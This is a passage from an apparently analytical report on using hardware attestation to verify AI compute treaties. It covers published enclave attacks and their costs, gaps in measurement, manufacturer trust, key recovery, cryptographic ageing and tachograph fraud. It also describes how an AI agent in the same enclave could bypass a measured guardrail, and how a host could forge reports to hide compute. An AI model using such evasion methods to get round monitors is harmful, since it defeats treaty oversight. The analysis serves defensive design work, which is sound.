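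Apple's newer deployment reduces this dependence somewhat. In June 2026, Apple announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a log of all the hardware in this part of the system. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. Apple also requires that outsiders be able to check the software underneath the virtual machines, and Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google made that software open source. This addresses the hypervisor problem and is the part of the design most worth copying in a treaty. In June, though, the deployment was still a preview, and Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

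Google's rival service started with less public evidence. In November 2025, Google relied on an outside auditor's review of the design and promised more ways for others to check it later. This might be enough for customers who trust the auditor, but rival states would each want to check the evidence themselves.

### What a matching hash leaves open

Even if the hardware is perfect and the final register matches exactly, the measurement may have missed something that affects what the program does. For example, if a monitoring program reads a setting from a file that nobody hashed, the host can switch off reporting without changing the measurement. Gloria Z says that Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's private AI system heavily emphasized such gaps, and that feature flags, environment variables and startup options all need to be measured. Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, deals with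 this by measuring a configuration file and a small startup program that enforces it. The startup program also collects the GPUs' reports and adds the results to the measurement.

Even a complete measurement shows only which program started. Jin and colleagues used an enclave to run a guardrail, which is software that checks an AI agent's requests and answers for unsafe content. The aim was to let users confirm that the guardrail had checked each answer. In simulated attacks, users' software detected a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 trials, as well as all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered answers. The cryptography ought to catch these simple attacks, so the results mainly show that the system worked as designed.

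The guardrail itself did much worse. On a standard set of conversations, it missed 46 per cent of the unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of the examples it flagged were safe. Any of these mistakes could have come with a valid attestation. Publishing the guardrail's code also lets a dishonest developer practise getting around it. Because the developer's agent runs inside the same enclave without being measured, a flaw in the measured program could let the agent bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

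The program's inputs can be wrong too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a way for a funding agency to prove how it used AI to score applications. The system hashes each application as it arrives and again after removing hidden text, then signs these hashes together with the score and the measurements of the model and scoring rules. An auditor could use the signed record to tell whether the agency had dropped a page or later changed the score, but not whether the applicant's results were real. Similarly, a monitor of AI training could confirm that the approved program had counted the operations in a log, but this would not show that the host had logged every operation.

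### Publishing and reproducing reference values

A reference value is useful only if the monitor knows which program it belongs to. The best way to find out is for both sides to compile the agreed source code themselves and compare the hashes. The build must be reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Many builds are not reproducible; the compiler may insert the date, for example. Any difference in the file changes the hash completely, so the monitor cannot tell from the hash alone whether the cause is a new date or a back door.

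To make a build reproducible, the parties have to fix the exact version of every tool and library it uses. They also have to trust the compiler, the problem that led the British and Norwegian engineers to try assembly code. A common substitute is to let an outside service compile the program and sign a statement about where it came from. Gloria Z mentions GitHub Actions, but Microsoft owns GitHub, so a Chinese monitor would have little reason to rely on it for evidence about an American data centre.

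NVIDIA produces the reference values for the GPU's own firmware and driver as it builds the software, then signs and hosts them. A monitor can confirm that a GPU runs what NVIDIA released, but cannot confirm what that software does without the source code. The host might accept this limit more readily than the monitor, because it already relies on NVIDIA's software to do its work.

Reference values also change with every update. When someone finds a flaw, the monitor should stop accepting the old version, but a host with thousands of machines needs time to install the new one. If the parties allow 30 days, the host can exploit a publicly known flaw for that long and still pass every check, but if they allow one day, an honest host will probably fail some checks. A treaty could shorten the deadline for serious flaws and require the host to pause any affected machines it cannot update in time.

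### Relying on the manufacturer

Two rival states that use NVIDIA's GPUs both depend on its root certificate and have to trust the company not to certify false keys. NVIDIA also runs services used in the checks. One supplies reference values, another reports whether certificates are still valid, and a third, the Remote Attestation Service, examines a GPU's evidence and issues a signed verdict. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows what the verdict contains, including whether the nonce and measurements matched and which driver and firmware versions were present. Intel offers a combined check in which it verifies TDX itself and NVIDIA verifies the GPU.

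Letting NVIDIA do the checking is convenient for a company, but a treaty monitor should do as much of it as it can itself. NVIDIA's software can run the checks locally, and the IETF, the internet standards body, documents a public interface for downloading the reference values. A monitor could keep its own copies of these values and of the certificates. It would still need up-to-date revocation data from NVIDIA, and the US government might order the company to stop supplying that data or to revoke the certificates of every GPU in China. China's declared chips would then fail their checks even though nobody there had tampered with them. NVIDIA also collects the internet address of anyone who uses its attestation services and the unique identity of each GPU, so an American company could learn which chips inspectors were checking and when.

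Apple's use of two independent roots suggests a partial solution, because a forger would need help from both companies, or the keys of both. But Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so their independence from one another would not reassure China. A treaty would need one root from each side, similar to Simmons's separate signing units. Even then, a second chip can attest only to what it can measure itself. A Chinese security chip on the circuit board could hash the firmware as the server loads it, but would have to rely on the GPU's own report of what happens inside the GPU.

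Open chip designs might help more in the long run. Gloria Z mentions two open designs for roots of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra, and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products. Both states could study such a design before a manufacturer built it into a GPU. They would still have to make sure that the factory followed the design and kept no copies of the keys. A chip can avoid receiving a key from the factory by using a physically unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny random differences in the chip's circuits. Someone trustworthy would still have to record which public key belonged to which chip.

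### A machine that reports on its owner

Critics objected to attestation long before anyone proposed it for treaties. A TPM lets a company verify remotely which software a computer is running, and the computer's owner cannot falsify the result. The company could then refuse to serve anyone who uses a different operating system or has modified a program. Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement, called this "treacherous computing" because the computer keeps keys secret from its owner and can disobey them. In 2015 he considered the TPMs then in PCs harmless because companies had failed to use them to restrict copying, but he later described TPM 2.0 as the threat he had warned about.

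Defenders can reply that people often want to use a machine that its owner cannot control. A hospital that rents a cloud server wants to keep its patients' records safe from the cloud company, and an iPhone user wants the same protection from Apple. Under a treaty, the host government has also agreed to the restriction in return for a similar one on its rival. This answers the objection for that government, but companies own most of the chips and may have had no say. A government could also later use the same mechanism to decide which programs its own citizens may run. A treaty could reduce that risk by specifying exactly what the chips report and letting outsiders inspect the software, as Apple does.

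Attestation also threatens privacy, because a device that signs everything with one unique key leaves a trail. If two websites compare signatures, they can see that the same computer visited both. TPM 1.2 included a remedy called direct anonymous attestation, which works roughly like this:

1. The chip chooses a secret number *f*. An issuer confirms that the chip is genuine and signs a credential for *f* without seeing it.
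2. For each attestation, the chip takes a number *ζ*, which it can derive from the verifier's name, and calculates a pseudonym *N* = *ζ*ᶠ mod *p*, where *p* is a large public prime.
3. It proves that it has a credential for the *f* in this pseudonym, without revealing either the credential or *f*.

As an example with small numbers, let *p* = 23 and suppose two chips have the secrets 6 and 9. If *ζ* is 5, their pseudonyms are 8 and 11. If *ζ* is 7, they are 4 and 15. A verifier that always uses the same *ζ* can recognise a returning chip, but two verifiers that use different values of *ζ* cannot match up their records when the numbers are realistically large.

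A treaty monitor could use this to count chips. If it set a new *ζ* each month and received 10,000 valid attestations, each with a different pseudonym, it would know that they came from 10,000 different chips. It wouldn't learn the chips' serial numbers, and it couldn't track any chip from one month to the next. A host worried about revealing how it distributes its hardware might prefer this to ordinary certificates.

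The scheme hides a chip's identity but does not address Stallman's main complaint, because the owner still cannot make the chip give a false answer. It also makes stolen keys harder to block. Under the basic scheme, a monitor can block a stolen secret only if it has obtained *f* and can calculate the matching pseudonym, whereas it can revoke an ordinary certificate on suspicion. The industry has put little emphasis on anonymity. TPM 2.0 made the feature optional for PCs, and NVIDIA's certificates uniquely identify each GPU. Most proposed AI agreements would need to identify individual chips for their registries of chip locations.

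## Judging how hard the hardware is to break, and recovering when it breaks

Attestation works only while the processor's signing key stays secret. In 2018 researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel's SGX with an attack called Foreshadow, which needed control of the machine's software but no special equipment. Intel issued patches and new keys, but the old keys still worked with any service that accepted them. CyberLink's PowerDVD relied on SGX to protect the keys that decrypt Blu-ray discs, and CyberLink accepted outdated machines because few customers would update their firmware to watch a film. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a survey of attacks on SGX, describes how researchers later used Foreshadow to extract an unpatched PC's attestation key, forged attestation reports with it and received the disc keys outside any enclave.

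### Attacks through the memory

The attacks published in 2025 target the wires between the processor and its memory. Data on these wires is encrypted, but less thoroughly on servers than on the first PCs with SGX. Those PCs could detect altered or outdated data but could protect at most 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel dropped these checks and chose encryption that always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same ciphertext. Someone watching the wires can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

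In September 2025, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham announced Battering RAM, an attack that uses a $50 circuit board called an interposer, placed between the processor and the memory. It gave the team access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven warned that someone with access to a server's motherboard could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. The same month, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue announced WireTap, which went further and extracted an SGX attestation key. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the machine was "in fully trusted status" at the time.

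The WireTap group then attacked servers that use the newer DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but the group built theirs for under $1,000 from secondhand parts. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and forged reports for both SGX and TDX. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered a program's signing key from inside a protected virtual machine. This is serious, but it doesn't by itself let anyone forge AMD's reports. Once everything is prepared, the attack takes about three minutes according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and about 15 minutes according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer who builds such systems.

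Chuang and colleagues also got past NVIDIA's attestation without breaking a GPU. They forged the main processor's report, then presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. This is a form of the relay attack described earlier, which can work even when no key has leaked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, that tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a network connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine.

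*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer for DDR5 memory that costs $159 in parts. Earlier equipment for attacking DDR5 was bulky and slowed the memory down, which made it easier to notice. The new board is small, works at full speed and needs only one brief visit to install, after which the attacker works through software. The team used it to pass off its own virtual machine as an approved one on Intel TDX. Intel's optional stronger memory protection would not have stopped this attack.

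A DDRop board has to stay in place, so an inspector who opened the server might find it. A host that has extracted a key, however, can remove the equipment it used and keep forging reports as long as the monitor accepts the key.

### Attacks that need only software

AMD's SEV-SNP has also had serious flaws that attackers can exploit without physical access. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found that someone who controls a server's startup firmware can mislead AMD's security processor and forge attestation reports. They reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it. In September 2026, *Mior* described another way to exploit the same part of the processor, with the same result. A treaty host could easily meet the conditions for either attack, because it controls its own servers' firmware.

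Other attacks expose data without forging reports. *SKYFALL* reveals data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors, and TDXRay lets a cloud host infer data from virtual machines on Intel processors. Such leaks would matter if a monitor wanted to test a model with questions that the host must not see. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends that programmers write protected software in a way that avoids the leak.

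| Attack | Access and equipment | What the attacker gained | Affected products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Software only | Attestation keys, forged reports | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access, $50 | Access to protected memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access, under $1,000 | Attestation key, forged reports | Intel SGX with DDR4 |
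| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access, under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, forged Intel reports, a program's key on AMD | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 |
| Fabricked (2026) | Software only | Forged reports | AMD SEV-SNP |
| BadFuse (2026) | Software only | Root secret, forged reports for any firmware version | AMD EPYC Milan |
| Mior (2026) | Software only | Forged reports | AMD SEV-SNP |
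| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit, $159 | Forged TDX reports, interference with AMD virtual machines | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 |

The equipment costs leave out the researchers' time and skill, which are the main expense. But a state can pay for those once and then attack as many servers as it likes, and the DDRop team has published its board designs and firmware.

### Why manufacturers exclude physical attacks

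Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it does not promise that SGX and TDX will prevent attacks with interposers. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no fix. Intel has also indicated that no update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

This is a reasonable choice for cloud customers, who want to protect large amounts of memory and can rely on the cloud company's guards. According to *Physical integrity*, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control. An attacker would have to get equipment past all of these, probably with help from several employees.

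The exclusion also seems to depend on what a manufacturer can fix cheaply. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists patches from December 2025 for an attack that requires physical access. AMD says this attack is also outside what it promises to protect against, but it released the patches as a precaution.

A treaty can't make this exclusion, because the host employs the guards. Suppose the host of the 10,000-chip data centre described earlier, which has eight GPUs per server, wants to hide what 100 of the chips are doing. It would have to forge reports for 13 servers. At 15 minutes per server, a prepared team could extract the keys in a little over three hours. The host would also need genuine GPU reports to go with the forged ones, but it owns plenty of GPUs that could supply them.

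*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware for verifying agreements should aim to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's equipment does, and need not be impossible to break. That makes sense here, since someone has to open the server to install an interposer. But much of the protection then depends on the seal on the server's case instead of the processor, and Johnston's group opened most seals in minutes. The monitor would also want cameras and surprise inspections, and the server would have to be sealed before it first reached the host.

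### Hardware built to resist its owner

Game consoles are a closer precedent than cloud servers, because the manufacturer sells each one to a possible attacker. Console makers earn much of their money from games, so they design the hardware to block copied games and unauthorised programs.

Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006 and lasted about four years. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had made a mathematical mistake when signing its software. The signature scheme is related to ElGamal's, described earlier, and needs a new random number *r* for each signature. Sony had used the same one repeatedly. In ElGamal's version, two messages signed with the same *r* also share the same *x*, which gives

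*m*₁ = *ux* + *ry*₁ and *m*₂ = *ux* + *ry*₂, mod (*p* − 1).

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key *u* and leaves *r* as the only unknown. In the earlier example, where *p* = 23 and *x* = 17, the message 9 has *y* = 15 and, with the same *r*, the message 10 has *y* = 12. Subtracting gives 1 = −3*r*, mod 22, so *r* = 7, and putting this back into either equation gives *u* = 6. An attacker could do this for Sony's real keys using only published software, so no casing would have helped. Because the keys were Sony's own, the mistake affected every console.

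The security of Nintendo's Switch console lasted just over a year. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the permanent startup code of its processor. Nintendo could fix the flaw in new consoles but not in the millions it had already sold.

Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, did much better. The first public attack to run unauthorised software on its operating system came in 2024, and it reached only the part that runs apps, which Microsoft had separated from the part that runs games. In March 2026, more than twelve years after the launch, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack that took over the startup code of the original model. The console's designers had assumed from the start that the owner was the attacker, and they treated everything outside the main chip, including the memory, as under the attacker's control.

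The Xbox One's security record may also be partly due to a lack of interest in attacking it. Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a developer mode, so hobbyists had less reason to attack the console. The fail0verflow group argued that the PlayStation 3 went unhacked for as long as it did because Sony originally let owners install Linux, an option it removed in 2010. A government would also keep a successful attack secret, so a monitor shouldn't treat a lack of published attacks as strong evidence that hardware is secure.

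Smart cards have an advantage over servers and consoles because they do very little and fit their processor and memory on one small chip, with no external memory wires to tap. Pirates still broke early pay-television cards repeatedly, and broadcasters responded by sending out new ones. In 2010 the engineer Christopher Tarnovsky announced that he had extracted secrets from an Infineon security chip used in TPMs after about six months of work with laboratory equipment.

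In 2024, the French company NinjaLab revealed a flaw in Infineon's code for making digital signatures. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level security certifications. It affected security keys that people use to log in to websites, and the keys' manufacturer could not update those it had already sold. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to open the device and have about €10,000 of equipment.

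An AI server can't be as simple as a smart card, but the part that signs its reports could be. A small security chip with its own memory would not be exposed to the attacks of 2025. It would still need a connection to the GPU to report what the GPU was doing, and a host could attack that connection instead. The wires to a GPU's fastest memory are much harder to reach than a main processor's memory slots, because that memory is inside the same package as the GPU's processor.

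### How far one leaked key reaches

If each device has its own key, someone who extracts one can forge reports for that device only. The damage is limited as long as the monitor keeps a register of devices and accepts only one report from each. In 2018, SGX attestation used an anonymous scheme similar to the one in TPMs, so one leaked key could cast doubt on many others.

Some keys protect a whole product line. On 31 March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted such a key from an Intel Gemini Lake processor, a cheap model for PCs. Intel (2026) explained that this key decrypts the individual SGX keys of the processors in that line. After breaking one device to get the key, an attacker would find the others much easier to break. Intel said that the work extended earlier research on badly configured machines and did not affect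 TDX. Intel had already stopped servicing one of the two affected versions.

At the top is the manufacturer's root key. If it leaked, the monitor would have to stop trusting every product that depends on it.

A secret that many devices share is as dangerous as a root key, even if each device also has a key of its own. Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private transactions, stored the same master key in every participant's SGX enclave. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes buying one vulnerable PC, joining the network by following its public instructions, and extracting the key. Anyone with that key could have decrypted every private transaction since the network began. A treaty system should avoid giving all its devices a common secret.

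AMD tries to limit the damage by giving each chip a different key for each version of its firmware. Every chip has a root secret *S*, and the secret for version *v* is the result of hashing *S* repeatedly:

*S*ᵥ = H(H(…H(*S*)…)), with 255 − *v* hashes.

Computing the secret for version 10 takes 245 hashes, and computing the one for version 11 takes 244. Someone who steals the version 10 secret can hash it once more to get the version 9 secret, but would have to reverse the hash function to get the version 11 secret. So if AMD fixes a flaw in version 10 by releasing version 11, the chip gets a new key that the thief can't calculate. The real scheme repeats this for several layers of firmware.

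It only works if the root secret *S* stays hidden. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted *S* using only software from EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. Their attack, BadFuse, exploits a firmware flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 and fixed in later versions. But a server's owner can reinstall the old firmware, extract *S*, and then sign reports that falsely list the newest version.

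AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. That would not satisfy a treaty monitor, which must assume that the host will install whichever firmware serves its interests. The root secret can't be changed, so a monitor should probably stop relying on Milan processors.

### A recovery that took a year

After a break, the manufacturer first writes a patch. The owners install it, the processors attest again with new keys, and the verifier stops accepting the old ones. Anything that nobody can patch needs replacing. The attack that the researchers used on Secret Network began with a flaw called ÆPIC Leak, and *How Stuff Gets eXposed* gives the dates:

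| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | Researchers privately report the flaw to Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 1 October 2022 | Researchers confirm that it affects Secret Network |
| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network stops admitting new machines |
| 2 November 2022 | It again admits processor types without the flaw |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel's attestation service starts to distinguish patched machines from unpatched ones |
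| January 2023 | The change reaches popular servers and desktops |

Intel made its first change almost a year after the flaw was privately reported and 112 days after it became public. It was giving computer makers time to distribute the patch, which had taken them almost two months on average after publication for six major SGX flaws. Intel had originally planned to take until March 2023. Meanwhile, its service went on accepting machines that anyone could break with published code. In 112 days, the 10,000-chip data centre could carry out about 97 training runs of 10²⁴ operations each.

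Secret Network acted in three days, much faster than Intel, because it could refuse new machines without waiting for the patch. A monitor should have the same power to stop accepting a type of processor on its own judgement. This is harder under a treaty, since the host may depend on thousands of those processors and have done nothing wrong. The agreement could let the host keep using them under closer observation, such as by on-site inspectors, until it has patched them.

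Patching also can't undo an earlier key theft or show whether one happened. Secret Network's developers estimated that 4 per cent of the machines that joined before October 2022 were potentially vulnerable, but nobody could find out whether someone had used one to steal the master key. A monitor would have a similar problem with old reports. Reports it received before the key leaked are still good evidence, but it may never learn when the leak happened. It would have to treat the whole doubtful period as a gap and look for other evidence, such as camera pictures and power records.

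No patch exists for the memory attacks of 2025. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's customer forum, a user called Elod pointed out that someone could have stolen a processor's key months or years before its owner installed the chip, particularly if it was secondhand. He asked how to restore trust in such a machine and whether inspecting the server and locking it up would be enough, but the thread shows no reply.

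*Physical integrity* describes a possible answer. Intel has designed a way for a data centre's operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular machine. Resetting the machine to its factory state gives it a new identity, so the old statement no longer applies and reports forged under the old identity fail the check. The tools for this were not yet available when the essay appeared. Under a treaty, the monitor would want to be present for the reset, record the new identity and immediately seal the server. It would also need to sign the statement itself, because a host that wants to cheat would vouch for its own machines.

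### When a manufacturer retires its service

A treaty may last longer than a manufacturer's support for the hardware it relies on. In April 2025 Intel shut down the service that checked the original type of SGX report. Newer servers could already use a different method, but Intel could no longer verify reports from older PCs that lacked the features this method required, even if nobody had broken the hardware.

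Intel is retiring SGX after its next generation of server processors to concentrate on TDX, Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. That is generous for a commercial product, but a treaty that started in 2027 and relied on SGX could lose support within five or six years.

A monitor that keeps its own copies of the certificates and verification software can still check old reports. But neither side can issue security patches without the manufacturer's source code and signing keys. A contract with the manufacturer should set a minimum period of support and require the manufacturer to hand over what the parties need if it ends support early.

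### When the algorithms get old

Everything so far assumes that the host can't calculate a private key from the public one. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896. Both used AI agents to adapt existing software to GPUs, and ran it on idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys, and that group would include any state with AI data centres worth monitoring.

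Current attestation systems mostly avoid keys that short. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sign their reports with elliptic-curve keys, which rely on a different mathematical problem. But the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American post-quantum standards were not affected. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reported that one widely used form of RSA was safe. Until the companies publish more, a treaty designer can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on attestation reports.

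The post-quantum standards specify algorithms that should withstand large quantum computers, which could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the first three standards in 2024, and governments and companies had planned to adopt them over about a decade. That schedule now looks too slow. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that the US National Security Agency had told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

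The new signatures are large. A common elliptic-curve signature takes up 96 bytes, while one from ML-DSA, the main new standard, takes up between 2,420 and 4,627. The data format that Crawford and Chadwick described reserved 40 bytes for each signature, and would need at least 60 times as much for an ML-DSA signature. The extra size is no problem for a data centre's network, but it can be a problem for a small sensor or an old security chip.

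Changing the algorithm inside a processor is harder. The signature algorithm for the attestation report may be replaceable, because firmware can often calculate that signature. But the permanent startup code checks the manufacturer's signature on the first piece of firmware with an algorithm that is fixed when the chip is made, and changing it requires a new chip. If that algorithm is broken, the host can forge the manufacturer's signature and load its own firmware, which can then put a valid post-quantum signature on a false report.

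Where an update is possible, it is easier to do before the old algorithm fails. While that algorithm is still secure, each device can use its old key to sign a request for a new one, and the monitor can renew thousands of keys remotely. Once the algorithm fails, anyone could forge such a request, so inspectors would have to record each new public key in person. At five minutes per chip, one inspector would need about 104 eight-hour days for 10,000 chips. The monitor also needs to protect its archive before the algorithm fails, because old reports lose their value as evidence once anyone could have forged them. It can do this by hashing the whole archive and having both sides sign the hash with a post-quantum algorithm.

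The new algorithms could fail as well. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for the American standards, in about an hour on a single processor core. A treaty device should therefore sign each report with an old algorithm and a new one, and the monitor should require both signatures, so a forger would have to break both algorithms. For the permanent startup code, the safest choice is probably a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions. Some of these schemes allow only a limited number of signatures per key, but this matters little because a manufacturer signs firmware only a few times a year.

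## Making sure the device reports on the real activity

A host can mislead the monitor without tampering with a device's keys or software, either by feeding the sensor a false signal or by doing the forbidden work somewhere that has no device. European hauliers have done both for decades to get around the tachographs that record their drivers' hours.

EU rules limit driving hours because tired drivers cause accidents. In treaty terms, the haulage company is the host and the road inspectors are the monitor. The company keeps the truck in its own yard overnight and can save money by cheating, since staff account for 30 to 40 per cent of operating costs, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011). A treaty called AETR, after its French title, also requires tachographs on international journeys in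 many countries outside the EU. Russia and Ukraine both belong to it, so it is a rare example of trusted hardware shared by governments at war.

### How a digital tachograph works

The EU has required digital tachographs in new trucks and buses since 2006. Before that, a stylus drew the truck's speed on a waxed paper disc. In the digital version, a motion sensor on the gearbox sends electrical pulses along a cable to a sealed unit in the cab, which turns them into a distance:

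distance = number of pulses / *k*

where *k* is the number of pulses per kilometre for that truck. An approved workshop measures *k*, enters it and seals the equipment. If the true value is 8,000 and a dishonest workshop enters 8,889, a truck travelling at 90 km/h appears to be doing 81, and the unit signs the false figure.

The sensor also sends an encrypted count of its pulses. The unit compares this with the ordinary pulses, so someone who cuts into the cable can't add or remove pulses unnoticed. For this the sensor and the unit need a common key, which the workshop sets up by pairing them. In the first digital model, every unit holds a number *A*, every workshop card holds a number *B*, and the unit combines them:

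master key = *A* ⊕ *B*

where ⊕ means writing 1 wherever the bits of the two numbers differ and 0 wherever they match. The unit then uses the master key to agree on a new key with that particular sensor. Nobody can pair a false sensor without a workshop card. But *A* and *B* are the same throughout the system, so someone who extracted both could build false sensors for any truck.

Four kinds of smart card control access to the unit:

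| Card | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
| Driver | Record driving and rest, with 28 days of history on the card |
| Company | Download the records of its own vehicles |
| Workshop | Pair the sensor and calibrate the unit |
| Control | Read the full record during an inspection |

National authorities certify the keys in units and cards, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, certifies the national authorities with a single root key. The *Digital Tachograph System European Root Policy* (2004) set the first rules for the root key. It came from a unit of the Joint Research Centre that also worked on nuclear safeguards.

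An inspector can download a driver's card in one to five minutes. In 2011, downloading the unit typically took 15 to 60 minutes, so inspectors often checked only the card, even though the unit's fuller record gave them a better chance of detecting fraud.

### Anderson's warning

In 1998, when the digital tachograph was still a prototype, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used figures for 1,060 British convictions to examine how people cheated with existing tachographs in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*. In 68 per cent of the drivers' cases, nobody had tampered with the equipment. Another 25 per cent involved tampering with the signal or power supply to the tachograph, and only about 5 per cent involved the recording unit itself.

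A common fraud needed only two drivers and some spare paper discs. One driver set out from Dundee and the other from Southampton, about 800 km away. They met in the middle, swapped trucks and drove home, which put both over the daily driving limit. Each then showed inspectors only half of their discs, to make it look as if they had spent every other night at the meeting point.

Convictions are a poor guide to how common a fraud is when it is hard to detect. The most advanced device at the time was a switch hidden in the tachograph cable, which the driver controlled with a radio key fob. The driver could lower the recorded speed by 10 or 20 per cent or cut it to zero, then restore normal recording when the police appeared. Only six of the convictions involved radio-controlled devices, but the authorities believed that their use was spreading.

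Inspectors caught most tampering by comparing the record with other information. For example, a paper disc that showed 600 km for a trip from Dundee to Southampton was false. Anderson warned that the digital design would discard much of this evidence, because it would keep a detailed speed history for only 24 hours and record where a journey started and ended only by region. He argued that a paper disc gave inspectors many small grounds for suspicion, whereas a digital device either showed a violation or didn't. He was right about the missing locations, and the European Commission acknowledged in 2011 that recording only the country was practically useless for enforcement.

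Anderson also expected criminals to forge cards on a large scale, because the prototype's cards appeared to rely on secrets common to the whole system. The Commission's 2011 assessment doesn't describe forgery on that scale. The later design gave each piece of equipment its own certified key, which is close to what Anderson had recommended and probably helped. More generally, he advised expecting tamper resistance to fail eventually and planning the recovery from the start.

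### Magnets and borrowed cards

Inspectors in the EU found around 300,000 offences involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks in 2007 and 2008, or about 3 per cent. British authorities reported fraud or manipulation in 10 to 20 per cent of their checks. Britain's rate may have been higher because its inspectors were unusually well trained and better at picking out suspicious trucks, rather than because manipulation was more common there. Britain carried out most of its checks with 258 officers, while Germany had 5,937.

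European police and inspection organisations estimated that misuse of driver cards made up about 40 per cent of tachograph fraud. Drivers borrowed cards, or reported theirs lost and got a second one from another country. The same organisations attributed about 30 per cent of tachograph offences to magnets and similar devices that interfered with the motion sensor. Encryption does not prevent magnet tampering, because the count is already wrong when the sensor encrypts it.

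Seals were supposed to reveal tampering with the sensor, but the EU had no common standard for them and anyone could buy fakes online. Some workshops were also dishonest, and some haulage companies owned the workshops that calibrated their trucks. To catch dishonest workshops, Dutch inspectors sometimes turned up just after a calibration and asked the workshop to repeat it. Delays could also give drivers time to remove a tampering device. In one French example, inspectors who stopped a suspicious truck at night had to wait until morning for a workshop to examine it.

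### Satellite positions and roadside readers

An amendment that took effect in 2011 required better resistance to magnets and a second source of information about the truck's movement. New vehicles in the EU have had a "smart" tachograph since 2019. It records the truck's position by satellite at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. The second version also records border crossings. It has been compulsory in new heavy vehicles since August 2023, and EU Reporter gives August 2025 as the deadline for replacing the first version in trucks on international routes.

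Recorded positions bring back the comparison that inspectors used to make with paper discs. A road is never shorter than a straight line, so

recorded distance ≥ straight-line distance between the two positions.

If the positions are 200 km apart and the sensor recorded 150 km, something is wrong. The test doesn't catch an error when the truck drives in a circle, but the unit can also compare the two sources continuously and log a conflict if the satellite receiver shows movement while the sensor shows none.

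The hauliers' association IRU (2012) warned that people would manipulate satellite positioning too. A transmitter near the truck can imitate the satellites' signals. Galileo, the EU's satellite system, now authenticates its navigation messages so that receivers can reject forged ones, but this doesn't stop someone from recording real signals and replaying them after a delay. Still, a driver who wants to hide a journey now has to make the sensor and the receiver give consistent false readings, which is harder than attaching a magnet.

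The smart tachograph also lets inspectors read a few warning signs by short-range radio as a truck drives past. These include a recent sensor fault, a power interruption and driving without a card. Inspectors use the readings only to decide which trucks to stop, not to issue automatic fines.

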